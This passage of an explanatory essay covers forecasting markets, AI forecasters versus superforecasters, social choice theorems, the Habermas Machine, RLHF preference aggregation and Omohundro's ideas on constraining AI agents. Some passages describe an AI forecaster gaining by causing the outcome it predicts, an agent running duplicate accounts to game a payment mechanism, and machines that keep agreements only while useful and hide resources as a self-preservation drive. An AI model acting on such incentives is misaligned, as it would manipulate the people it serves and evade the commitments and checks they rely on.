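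A single price also doesn't show how events are connected. The towns may want to know how a ceasefire would change the risk of an attack, or how an attack would affect the electricity supply. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Hanson's rule can cover them all with a maximum loss of 1,386 when *b* is 100, the same as for 20 separate markets. But its formula adds up a term for every combination, and 60 questions have more than a quintillion combinations. A structured model reduces the computation by recording which quantities directly affect which others.

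Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such models since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that has changed considerably. It was originally meant to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part would have used machine learning to help experts build the models, but ARIA cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founder, David Dalrymple, explains that ordinary AI systems had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon be able to do much of this work anyway.

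In May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million saved to software tools and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids. The plan keeps the world-modelling tools but widens their purpose.

Ammann wants a common mathematical language for expressing and combining different kinds of model. For example, a differential equation for the flow of electricity could connect to a probabilistic model of when equipment fails. AI agents would store the models in a shared database, and each would work on its own copy. When two agents' changes conflicted, the database would identify the assumption they had broken. The database's proof-checking functions belong with the methods for constraining agents. People would use separate tools to state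 their assumptions, including knowledge spread across several parties, and to look for errors.

By mid-2026, this toolkit was fully funded and being built, with the programme due to end in late 2027. ARIA lists active theoretical projects on world models at the universities of Bristol and Sussex. Some models are already finished. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. These could inform decisions about getting drugs to patients, but they cover only one industry and are not a general shared model.

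Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov have described a more ambitious system, the *Gaia Network*. It would resemble the World Wide Web, with causal models of parts of the world in place of pages. People and AI systems would use the models to make predictions, and an economy of models and data would help make the models more accurate over time. Kaufmann also explains how the network might make scientific research more efficient.

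In a draft of the architecture, Kaufmann proposes that agents reuse each other's beliefs through partial pooling, a statistical method that moves an estimate based on little data towards the average of similar cases. Suppose farms across the network gain 4% on average from a new way of planting, but four trials at one farm show a gain of 10%. If the network's average counts for as much as four trials, the farm's new estimate is 7%. If the farm had run 36 trials with the same result, the estimate would be (36 × 10 + 4 × 4)/40, or 9.4%. The agents would sign their claims cryptographically, and others could check them through random audits or proofs that keep the data private.

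Cryptographic checks can show that an agent calculated its answer correctly from its data, but not that the data are true, so the network would still need a reason for people to report honestly. The published work describes a design, and an illustrated introduction to the *Gaia Network* leaves open how the network would fit with intellectual property, courts and existing ways of dealing with bad actors.

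### AI forecasters against people

Shared models also need accurate contributions, and AI systems have recently become strong candidates to supply them. In ForecastBench, a continuing test, the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the rest come from data series such as share prices. In an earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute found that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and expected the AI systems to catch up in November 2026.

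AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning. On the questions from forecasting sites, it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

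The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the different questions that the AI systems answered later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

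ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price for these questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did reliably worse than the price they saw, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat the price when tested individually. Dominus considers those tests fair because other people had already singled the two out.

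The table shows Dominus's figures on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's basic models answered the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic AI models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Basic AI models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
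| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have scored higher if they had copied the price. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the people and programs that had set that price. Cassi's system added something, but much less than its full score suggests.

Direct contests between people and bots don't rely on a frozen human score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For yes-or-no questions, it uses each team's median forecast. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. Metaculus reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a gap of 0.26 points for the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. In the summer contest, four of the professionals beat every individual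 bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

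The Cup covers about four months, and its human entrants may not be the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such wins to exhibition results. Still, the wins and the team contests together make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to expert forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

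### Combining forecasters who make the same mistakes

If the best people and AI systems are about equally accurate, combining them should help to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of σ, any two errors have a correlation of ρ, and a group averages *n* forecasts. The average then has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten AI models each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error to 3.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces it only to 8 points, and even averaging a thousand such models reduces it only to 7.7. Adding one person with the same typical error, whose mistakes are unrelated to the models', helps more than adding 990 models: giving that person's forecast and the ten models' average equal weight reduces the error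 to 6.4 points.

Results from Metaculus support using a small team of bots. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten were about 2 points behind. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. The extra bots were less accurate, so the larger teams' scores don't directly measure how correlated the bots' errors were. One bot maker included the model Grok because its errors correlated weakly with the other models' errors.

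There is less evidence about people and AI working together. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's system as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Other leading forecasters use AI for research. These reports describe how forecasters use AI, but the contests above did not compare mixed teams with people or AI alone. If everyone consults the same systems, people's errors will become less independent.

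Market prices may lose their independence in the same way. AI forecasters rely on these prices, and a founder of the start-up Preseen predicted in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (The Straits Times) that AI systems would soon dominate the markets. A system learns little from a price set mainly by similar systems, even when the price appears to confirm its view.

Mistakes that people and machines share are the hardest to correct, because averaging their beliefs cannot remove an error that they all make in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It counts as one of their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year.

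### Questions that never resolve

A scoring rule can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, and some questions resolve too late for that to be useful. At 4% interest, $1 in 50 years is worth about 14 cents today, so a trader whose stake earns no interest would pay at most 14 cents for a share that is certain to pay $1 in 50 years. The price would then be a poor guide to the probability.

Questions about what causes what may never resolve. Suppose a town wants to know whether the radar reduces damage. It could run two markets, one on damage with the radar and one on damage without it, and refund the bets on the option it rejects. Suppose half of all years are dangerous, the radar always halves the risk, and the town uses it in 90% of dangerous years and 10% of calm ones.

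| | Dangerous year | Calm year | All years in which the town makes that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage with the radar | 20% | 2% | 18.2% |
| Chance of damage without it | 40% | 4% | 7.6% |

Traders with correct beliefs would set the prices in the last column, and the radar would seem to more than double the risk because its use is evidence that the year is dangerous. Comparing the two rows within each kind of year gives the right answer, but to do this the town must know and measure what makes a year dangerous.

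An AI forecaster could consider many such conditions with little effort, but it is harder to check whether it does so well. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect, which nobody can do with a real election or war. Success in the game would be encouraging, but real events have causes that the game does not include.

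### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty assumes that the probability of the event is fixed, but a trader may be able to change it. For example, someone who holds 138.6 shares that each pay $1 if the radar fails could gain $138.60 by breaking the radar.

A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. Suppose the town repairs the radar whenever the forecast chance of failure is above 50%, and repairs reduce the chance from 60% to 10%. Then no forecast the town receives can be accurate, because a forecast above 50% leads to repairs and a 10% chance of failure, while a forecast of 50% or less leads to no repairs and a 60% chance.

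Other forecasts make themselves true. If people trusted a forecaster enough, reporting a 90% chance that a bank will fail could cause enough withdrawals to make the chance 90%. Reporting 50% could cause fewer withdrawals and make the chance 50%. Both reports would be accurate, but the expected logarithmic score is −0.33 for the first and −0.69 for the second. The forecaster therefore scores better by causing the run, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict. A powerful AI system trained on this score could have the same incentive on a much larger scale.

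The town can avoid part of the problem by asking for the chance of failure both with and without repairs. Traders might still distort these forecasts to influence the decision. To prevent this, the town could flip a coin to make the decision in one case out of 20, settle bets only in those cases and pay 20 times the usual amount. The danger would then have no effect on the choice in those cases, and traders could not gain from the bets by influencing the town's other decisions. But the town would have to follow the coin flip, even when that meant leaving a failing radar unrepaired.

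## Making a joint decision from different preferences

The two towns may want different things from a shared defence budget even when they accept the same forecast. Suppose East wants a radar, West wants an evacuation road, and each would settle for shelters. They need a rule for weighing one town's gains against the other's. Economists have worked out what that rule must look like under some assumptions, and have proved that no rule can satisfy certain other requirements all at once.

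### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi applied the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to a group as well as to each of its members. He linked the two with the Pareto condition, the requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group prefers it too. He also required the group to be indifferent whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

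W(x) = w_1 × U_1(x) + … + w_n × U_n(x)

No weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

The proof relies on lotteries. Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. In a coin flip between two options, each member's expected utility is halfway between that member's utilities for the two options. The group obeys the same axioms, so its utility for the flip must also be halfway between its utilities for the options. The same reasoning applies to other odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities preserves averages in this way, apart from an added constant that affects no choice.

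The table gives hypothetical utilities for the two towns and the sums that result from different weights.

| | Radar | Shelters | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| East's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| West's utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Sum if East counts double | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Sum if West counts triple | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |

Each option wins under some weights, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one set of weights over another. It even permits giving one town all the weight.

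The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the weighted sum of people's utilities does not account for whether a procedure is fair. Suppose a shelter has one place left and two people need it equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the group gives the place to one of them or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. A group that agrees with them must either drop the independence axiom for its own choices or count fair treatment as part of what each person values.

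### Whose utility counts, and how much

Equal weights do not ensure that both towns count equally, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying all of East's utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying East's weight by 10. The table sets each town's best option to 1 and its worst to 0, which assumes that the difference between best and worst is equally important in both towns. That is a poor assumption if the radar would save lives in East while the road would save West ten minutes. Somebody has to compare the two gains, and they cannot do so from the towns' choices between lotteries alone.

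Omohundro hoped that a machine that maximised the sum of utilities for a whole society might behave well, but he points to another problem with adding up utilities, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people each have a utility of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. A world of 10 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a utility of 0.2 each, has a total of 2 trillion. A machine that maximises the total would prefer the second world.

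Harsanyi's theorem does not require this, because it covers a fixed group whose members exist whatever the group decides. When the number of people can change, the zero point of the scale also matters. Subtracting 0.2 from everyone's utility would leave each person's choices unchanged, but the larger world's total would fall to zero. Maximising the average instead avoids Parfit's example, but it would favour one ecstatic person over a billion people who were slightly less happy. Machines that can copy themselves would make the question practical if each copy counted as a member. Omohundro does not propose an answer. He wants people to build limited, safe systems first and use them to study such questions.

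### Voting with rankings

A group can avoid comparing strengths of preference by asking its members only to rank the options. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this creates its own difficulty. With three or more options, no method of turning members' rankings into a group ranking meets all of these requirements:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles.
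- It satisfies the Pareto condition.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always decide the result.

The board of three directors in the discussion of money pumps voted on two options at a time. This method meets every requirement except the ban on cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place in a ranking, but its result for two options can depend on where members rank the others.

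Suppose three councillors rank four options, which get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Two of them rank radar first, then shelters, road and sirens. The third, Dana, prefers shelters to radar but otherwise agrees. Radar wins with 8 points to 7 for shelters. If Dana instead submits shelters, road, sirens, radar, radar drops to 6 points and shelters win with 7. The group's order of radar and shelters has reversed, although each councillor still ranks those two in the same order as before.

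Dana also gained by lying. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from members' rankings, when at least three options can win, either makes one member a dictator or sometimes rewards a member for misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers methods that don't use rankings, including approval voting, one of the methods Omohundro recommends. Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on how others vote. A voter who likes shelters but prefers radar has to guess whether approving both will help shelters beat radar.

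The theorems leave designers a choice of which requirement to give up.

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A group ranking without cycles |
| Borda count | Independence from other options, and a guarantee that honesty is best |
| Median of the members' preferred amounts | The freedom to have any preferences |
| Using one member's ballot, drawn at random | A winner determined by the ballots alone |
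| Weighted sum of utilities | Reliance on rankings alone |
| Charging members for their effect on others | The freedom to have any preferences, because money must matter to everyone in a simple way |

The median works when the options lie on a single scale and each member wants the outcome to be as close as possible to one point on it. If three councillors want to spend $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000, the median is $60,000. The councillor who wants $100,000 gains nothing by asking for $1 million, because the median would still be $60,000.

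### Paying for influence

The rule that charges members for their effect on others comes from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Participants report how much money each option is worth to them, and the mechanism chooses the option with the highest total. Each participant *i* then pays

(highest total the others could have had without *i*) − (total the others get from the chosen option)

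Suppose Ana values option X at $50, while Ben and Cem value option Y at $30 and $10. X wins because its total value is $50 and Y's is $40. Without Ana, the others would have had Y, worth $40 to them. They get nothing from X, so Ana pays $40 and has a net gain of $10. Ben and Cem pay nothing because neither changed the result.

Ana cannot do better by lying. If she claimed $80, she would still pay $40, because her payment depends only on the others' reports. If she claimed $35, Y would be chosen and she would lose her $10 gain. In general, a participant's net gain is the total value of the chosen option, calculated from their own true value and the others' reports, minus an amount they cannot affect. The mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total, so an honest report leads it to pick the option that maximises the participant's net gain.

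This protects the mechanism against one liar, but not against two who exaggerate together. If only Ben exaggerates and claims $60, Y wins by 70 to 50, but Ben has to pay $40 for an option worth $30 to him. If Ben and Cem both claim $60, Y wins by 120 to 50. Y would still win by 60 to 50 if either claim were removed, so neither of them pays, and the group gets an option worth $40 instead of one worth $50.

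Now suppose Ben and Cem are two accounts belonging to one AI agent that values Y at $40. The agent would have to pay $50 to defeat Ana with a single account, but gets Y free with two. A mechanism for software agents therefore needs a reliable way to count its participants.

Giving Ana's $40 to Ben and Cem would change their incentives. If they split it equally, Ben could raise his claim to $39 without changing the decision. Ana would then pay $49, and his share would rise from $20 to $24.50. The group may therefore have to give the money to someone outside it or throw it away. A dollar may also mean much less to Ana than to Cem, so the option with the highest total in dollars may not produce the most well-being.

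### Why a group cannot pool beliefs and preferences separately

Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. When members also disagree about the odds, a group can go wrong by averaging their beliefs, adding up their utilities and choosing the option with the highest expected total. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave an example of this in 2004.

Two men are considering a duel. Each believes he has a 0.85 probability of winning. Winning is worth 1 to him, losing is worth −5, and calling off the duel is worth 0. For each man, the expected value of fighting is therefore 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Both prefer to fight, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too.

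If we average their beliefs, each man has a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5, or −2, so the group should prefer no duel. Weighting their beliefs differently would not change this, because the winner's 1 and the loser's −5 add up to −4 whoever wins.

The group could endorse the duel by using unequal weights, but only if the weights made one man almost a dictator. If the group adopts the first man's belief that he has an 85% chance of winning, his expected utility is 0.10, and the other man's is 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 5, or −4.10. The weighted sum is then positive only if the first man has more than 97.6% of the weight.

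In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no method that pools beliefs separately from preferences can always satisfy the Pareto condition, unless it lets one member dictate. In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved a similar result for groups that satisfy Savage's axioms. If the members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough, the group can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's preferences.

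Gilboa and his colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto condition so that a group must respect unanimous preferences only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Both duellists want to fight only because they disagree about who will win, and at least one of them must be wrong. Under the weaker condition, the group can use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities, which allows it to forbid the duel. This is persuasive for a duel, but the same rule would let a group override two people who want to make a small bet with their own money. People who think adults should be free to act on their own beliefs will want to keep the original Pareto condition for such cases.

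### Shifting influence towards the better forecaster

Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies what happens when a group keeps the Pareto condition but gives up the single set of shared beliefs. Two parties with different utility functions and different priors are deciding whether to build a machine together, and each judges the machine's policy by its own beliefs. Critch asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy looks better to one party without looking worse to the other.

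Such a policy starts with a weight w_i for each party, as in Harsanyi's theorem. After the machine has observed a history *h*, however, it acts as if the weight were proportional to

w_i × P_i(h)

where P_i(h) is the probability that party *i* had given to that history. The extra term comes from the definition of expected utility. Each party's expected utility averages over all the histories that might occur, using that party's own probabilities, so a history that East considered likely counts for more in East's average than in West's. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to work out what would serve it.

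Suppose two towns, East and West, share a machine that will award one of them a grant worth 1. East thinks there is an 80% chance of an attack this month, and West thinks there is a 40% chance. If the machine tosses a coin, each town expects 0.5. If it instead gives the grant to East after an attack and to West after a quiet month, East expects 0.8 and West expects 0.6, so both prefer this arrangement. The formula leads to the same arrangement. If the towns start with equal weights, an attack changes them to 2/3 for East and 1/3 for West, while a quiet month changes them to 1/4 and 3/4.

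Three months of attacks, with the same forecasts each month, would give East 8/9 of the weight. If the towns had held the same beliefs, the weights would not have changed, and the policy would maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The arrangement is a bet and, like the duel, it attracts both sides because they disagree. Somebody always gets the grant, so nothing is wasted, but the result can be harsh. The people in West need protection just as much after a bad forecast as before it, yet a machine that keeps to the policy may almost ignore them. West would also have a strong reason to demand new terms. Critch's result describes what the parties would accept before they learn who is right, so designers have little reason to expect from it that both will still accept the policy afterwards.

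### An AI mediator for small groups

The theorems take the options and the preferences as given, but people who talk before they decide may change their minds or think of a better option. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could help people do this. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

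The system combines two language models with an election. A small group, usually of five, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process has four steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
2. The other model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the leading statements.
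3. The participants rank these statements themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank them and say whether they prefer the revised winner to the original.

The developers used the Schulze method, a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote and resolves majority cycles by comparing chains of pairwise wins. Arrow's theorem still applies, and under this method the ranking of two drafts can depend on which other drafts are on the ballot.

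The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that won, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but participants still agreed more strongly with the AI's after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

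The criticisms improved the result. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because more effort had gone into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements were written without the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

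Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other people read each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change. However, the researchers found a similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything special about the AI.

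To check how the system treated minorities, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36. People's own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

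The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population. Over three weekly sessions, they discussed nine questions, and there was some evidence that their views shifted in the same direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum policy easier rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts, and the system does not check facts, so participants could agree on something false. Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a decision that requires a sacrifice.

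### From five people to thousands

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), half of the original team and new co-authors discuss how to extend the method. They explain why the system combines rankings instead of adding up predicted utilities. Adding up utilities would require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and participants could gain influence by overstating theirs. Rankings limit that tactic, but Dana's ballot shows that a participant can still gain by ranking dishonestly.

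They credit the election, more than any other part of the system, for the high endorsement. But the election is only as fair as the predicted votes. If the model misinterprets people who write in non-standard English, it will cast the wrong votes for them, and even a perfect voting rule cannot correct this. They suggest letting participants see the predictions and correct errors.

Given thousands of opinions, the system might also win support by producing bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether a statement reflected what people wrote. The proposed solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

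Deciding in stages can distort the result. If each stage followed a majority of six out of ten, the outcome could be decided by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives minorities some weight at each table, which should reduce the problem, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

Another limit is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate for them. This takes less of their attention but relies even more on predictions of what each person wants. Ford and colleagues found that language models' judgements of people's preferences did not fit any consistent utility function.

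Critics also dispute the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think discussion should aim at consensus. In 2024, Tessler's team replied to a similar concern by saying that a statement can record a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

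People's view of the AI can matter as much as the text it writes. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Korean participants in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system posted its own arguments against the majority. In others, it rewrote the junior member's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. The senior members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the junior members felt ignored even when the system had passed on their views. The Habermas Machine takes in everybody's opinion, so using it does not single out one person's view in the same way.

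### Training one model on many people's preferences

Developers of AI assistants also combine people's preferences, often without treating this as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they often fit a single reward function to many people's choices between pairs of answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how satisfied the average user will be with the result when users disagree.

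They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses answer *x* over answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

A higher β makes the better answer more likely to win, the reverse of its effect in the off-switch game. The distortion of a training method is

(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility after training)

in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best result.

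A numerical version of their argument shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, a minority of users love answer A, and the majority mildly prefer any other answer.

| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of every other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The minority choose A over another answer 99.3% of the time, and the majority do so 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of their comparisons with each other, so the results don't distinguish A from the rest. If there are many answers, a training method can do little better than pick one at random, which gives an average utility of about 0.08, while choosing A would have given 2.5 times as much.

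Collecting more comparisons does not help if each user provides only one. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but a choice between two answers can't become more certain than 100%, so most of that extra strength disappears. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.53 for 5 and 5.00 for 10. If each user makes several comparisons, a clever method might detect the minority from patterns in their choices, but the limit still applies to the standard methods.

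Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It treats training as a game between two players, each of whom picks a mixture of answers and tries to pick one that users prefer to the other player's. The model then draws its answers from the equilibrium mixture, which no other mixture beats on average. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

Standard training does worse. If nothing limits how far the model can change, it learns to give the answer with the highest Borda score, and for large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

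For example, suppose β is 10 and almost all users value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one user in 5,000 values only B, at 1. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the few users who value only B. If C appears in the comparisons tens of thousands of times as often as the others, B gets a higher reward than A. Now suppose the original model almost never gives answer C and training cannot change that. The choice is then between A and B, and training picks B, although A has 500 times the average utility. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the mixtures of answers that the model can actually produce.

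These are worst cases, and the paper does not measure how dissatisfied users of real assistants are. Its practical lesson is that the choice of answers to compare can change the outcome even when every user responds honestly. The same applies to public rankings that give each AI model a single score based on many people's comparisons.

A model can also do well on average while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the fact that an assistant often has some information about its users and can answer them differently. Suppose half of the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its preferred answer raises the average to 1. The problem is harder when groups overlap, since a young coffee expert,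 for example, belongs to two groups but gets one answer. Their method keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and combines these mixtures for each user. With enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each training participant's ratings into one simulated comparison. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served of six groups, where lower is better.

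| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Offering all four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Groupwise method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Learning one policy for everybody left the worst-served group worse off than no learning at all. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and they call the study exploratory. The main test also used perfectly reliable choices, which their theory's guarantees don't cover. When choices were noisier (β = 4), the groupwise method still did better than Nash learning, by 1.09 to 1.27.

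Giving people different answers works for coffee and for many questions to an assistant, but East and West must share one budget. All of these training methods also assume that people report their real preferences. A company that wanted its product recommended could pay raters to vote against the strongest rival in every comparison, much as Dana put radar last.

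## Contracts, markets and proofs that constrain AI agents

A fair joint decision is of little use if one party can ignore it. For example, East and West may agree to build shelters, but West may then withhold its money. A machine with the drives Omohundro predicts would keep such a promise only while that served its goal. Omohundro first argued that powerful agents would want binding agreements because fighting uses up resources. He later proposed hardware that blocks any action unless there is a proof that the rules allow it. Economists more often look to competitive markets, which can lead self-interested agents to an efficient result that none of them planned.

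### The cost of fighting

In *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, Omohundro (2010) starts from the physical limits on space, time, matter and free energy. Agents with different goals compete for these resources, but fighting uses them up. Suppose two machines dispute 100 units of energy and a fight would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better to split the 100 equally.

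The agreement has to bind both machines. Suppose one machine expects to grow much stronger by next year, when it would have a 95% chance of winning a fight. It would then expect 76 from fighting and could demand a new division. The other machine would expect only 4, so it may prefer to fight today, while it still expects 40. A contract that neither side can break removes that reason to attack early.

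A machine can also make itself harder to attack. Omohundro expects a machine with no rivals to be compact and efficient, with few spare parts, which would leave it very vulnerable in a conflict. If it had rivals, it would give up some efficiency to make its shape and movements hard to sense, store and predict. Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Nature of Self Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) had already listed one such defence, "energy encryption", as an effect of the drive for self-preservation.

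Energy encryption works because energy is useful only to someone who knows where it is and what form it takes. In a simple example, each box in a row holds one gas particle in its left or right half. Someone who knows which half is empty can put a piston there and let the particle push it. Someone who has to guess will often put the piston on the wrong side, and by the second law of thermodynamics will gain nothing on average. The owner can therefore arrange the particles in a pattern that looks random but comes from a secret key, so that a thief without the key can't get useful energy from the boxes.

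Omohundro gives no design or cost estimate for such a store. It would be better at deterring thieves than attackers who only want to disable the owner, since those attackers can destroy the boxes without reading them.

Omohundro also relies on problems that are easier to pose than to solve. A weak agent could set a stronger one a random puzzle and cooperate only if it receives the right answer, which it can check with little computation. The stronger agent then has to use computing power to solve the puzzle. Omohundro assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have answers that are much harder to find than to check. This assumption is not enough for the defence to work, because the conjecture concerns the hardest cases and the weak agent needs random puzzles that are nearly all hard.

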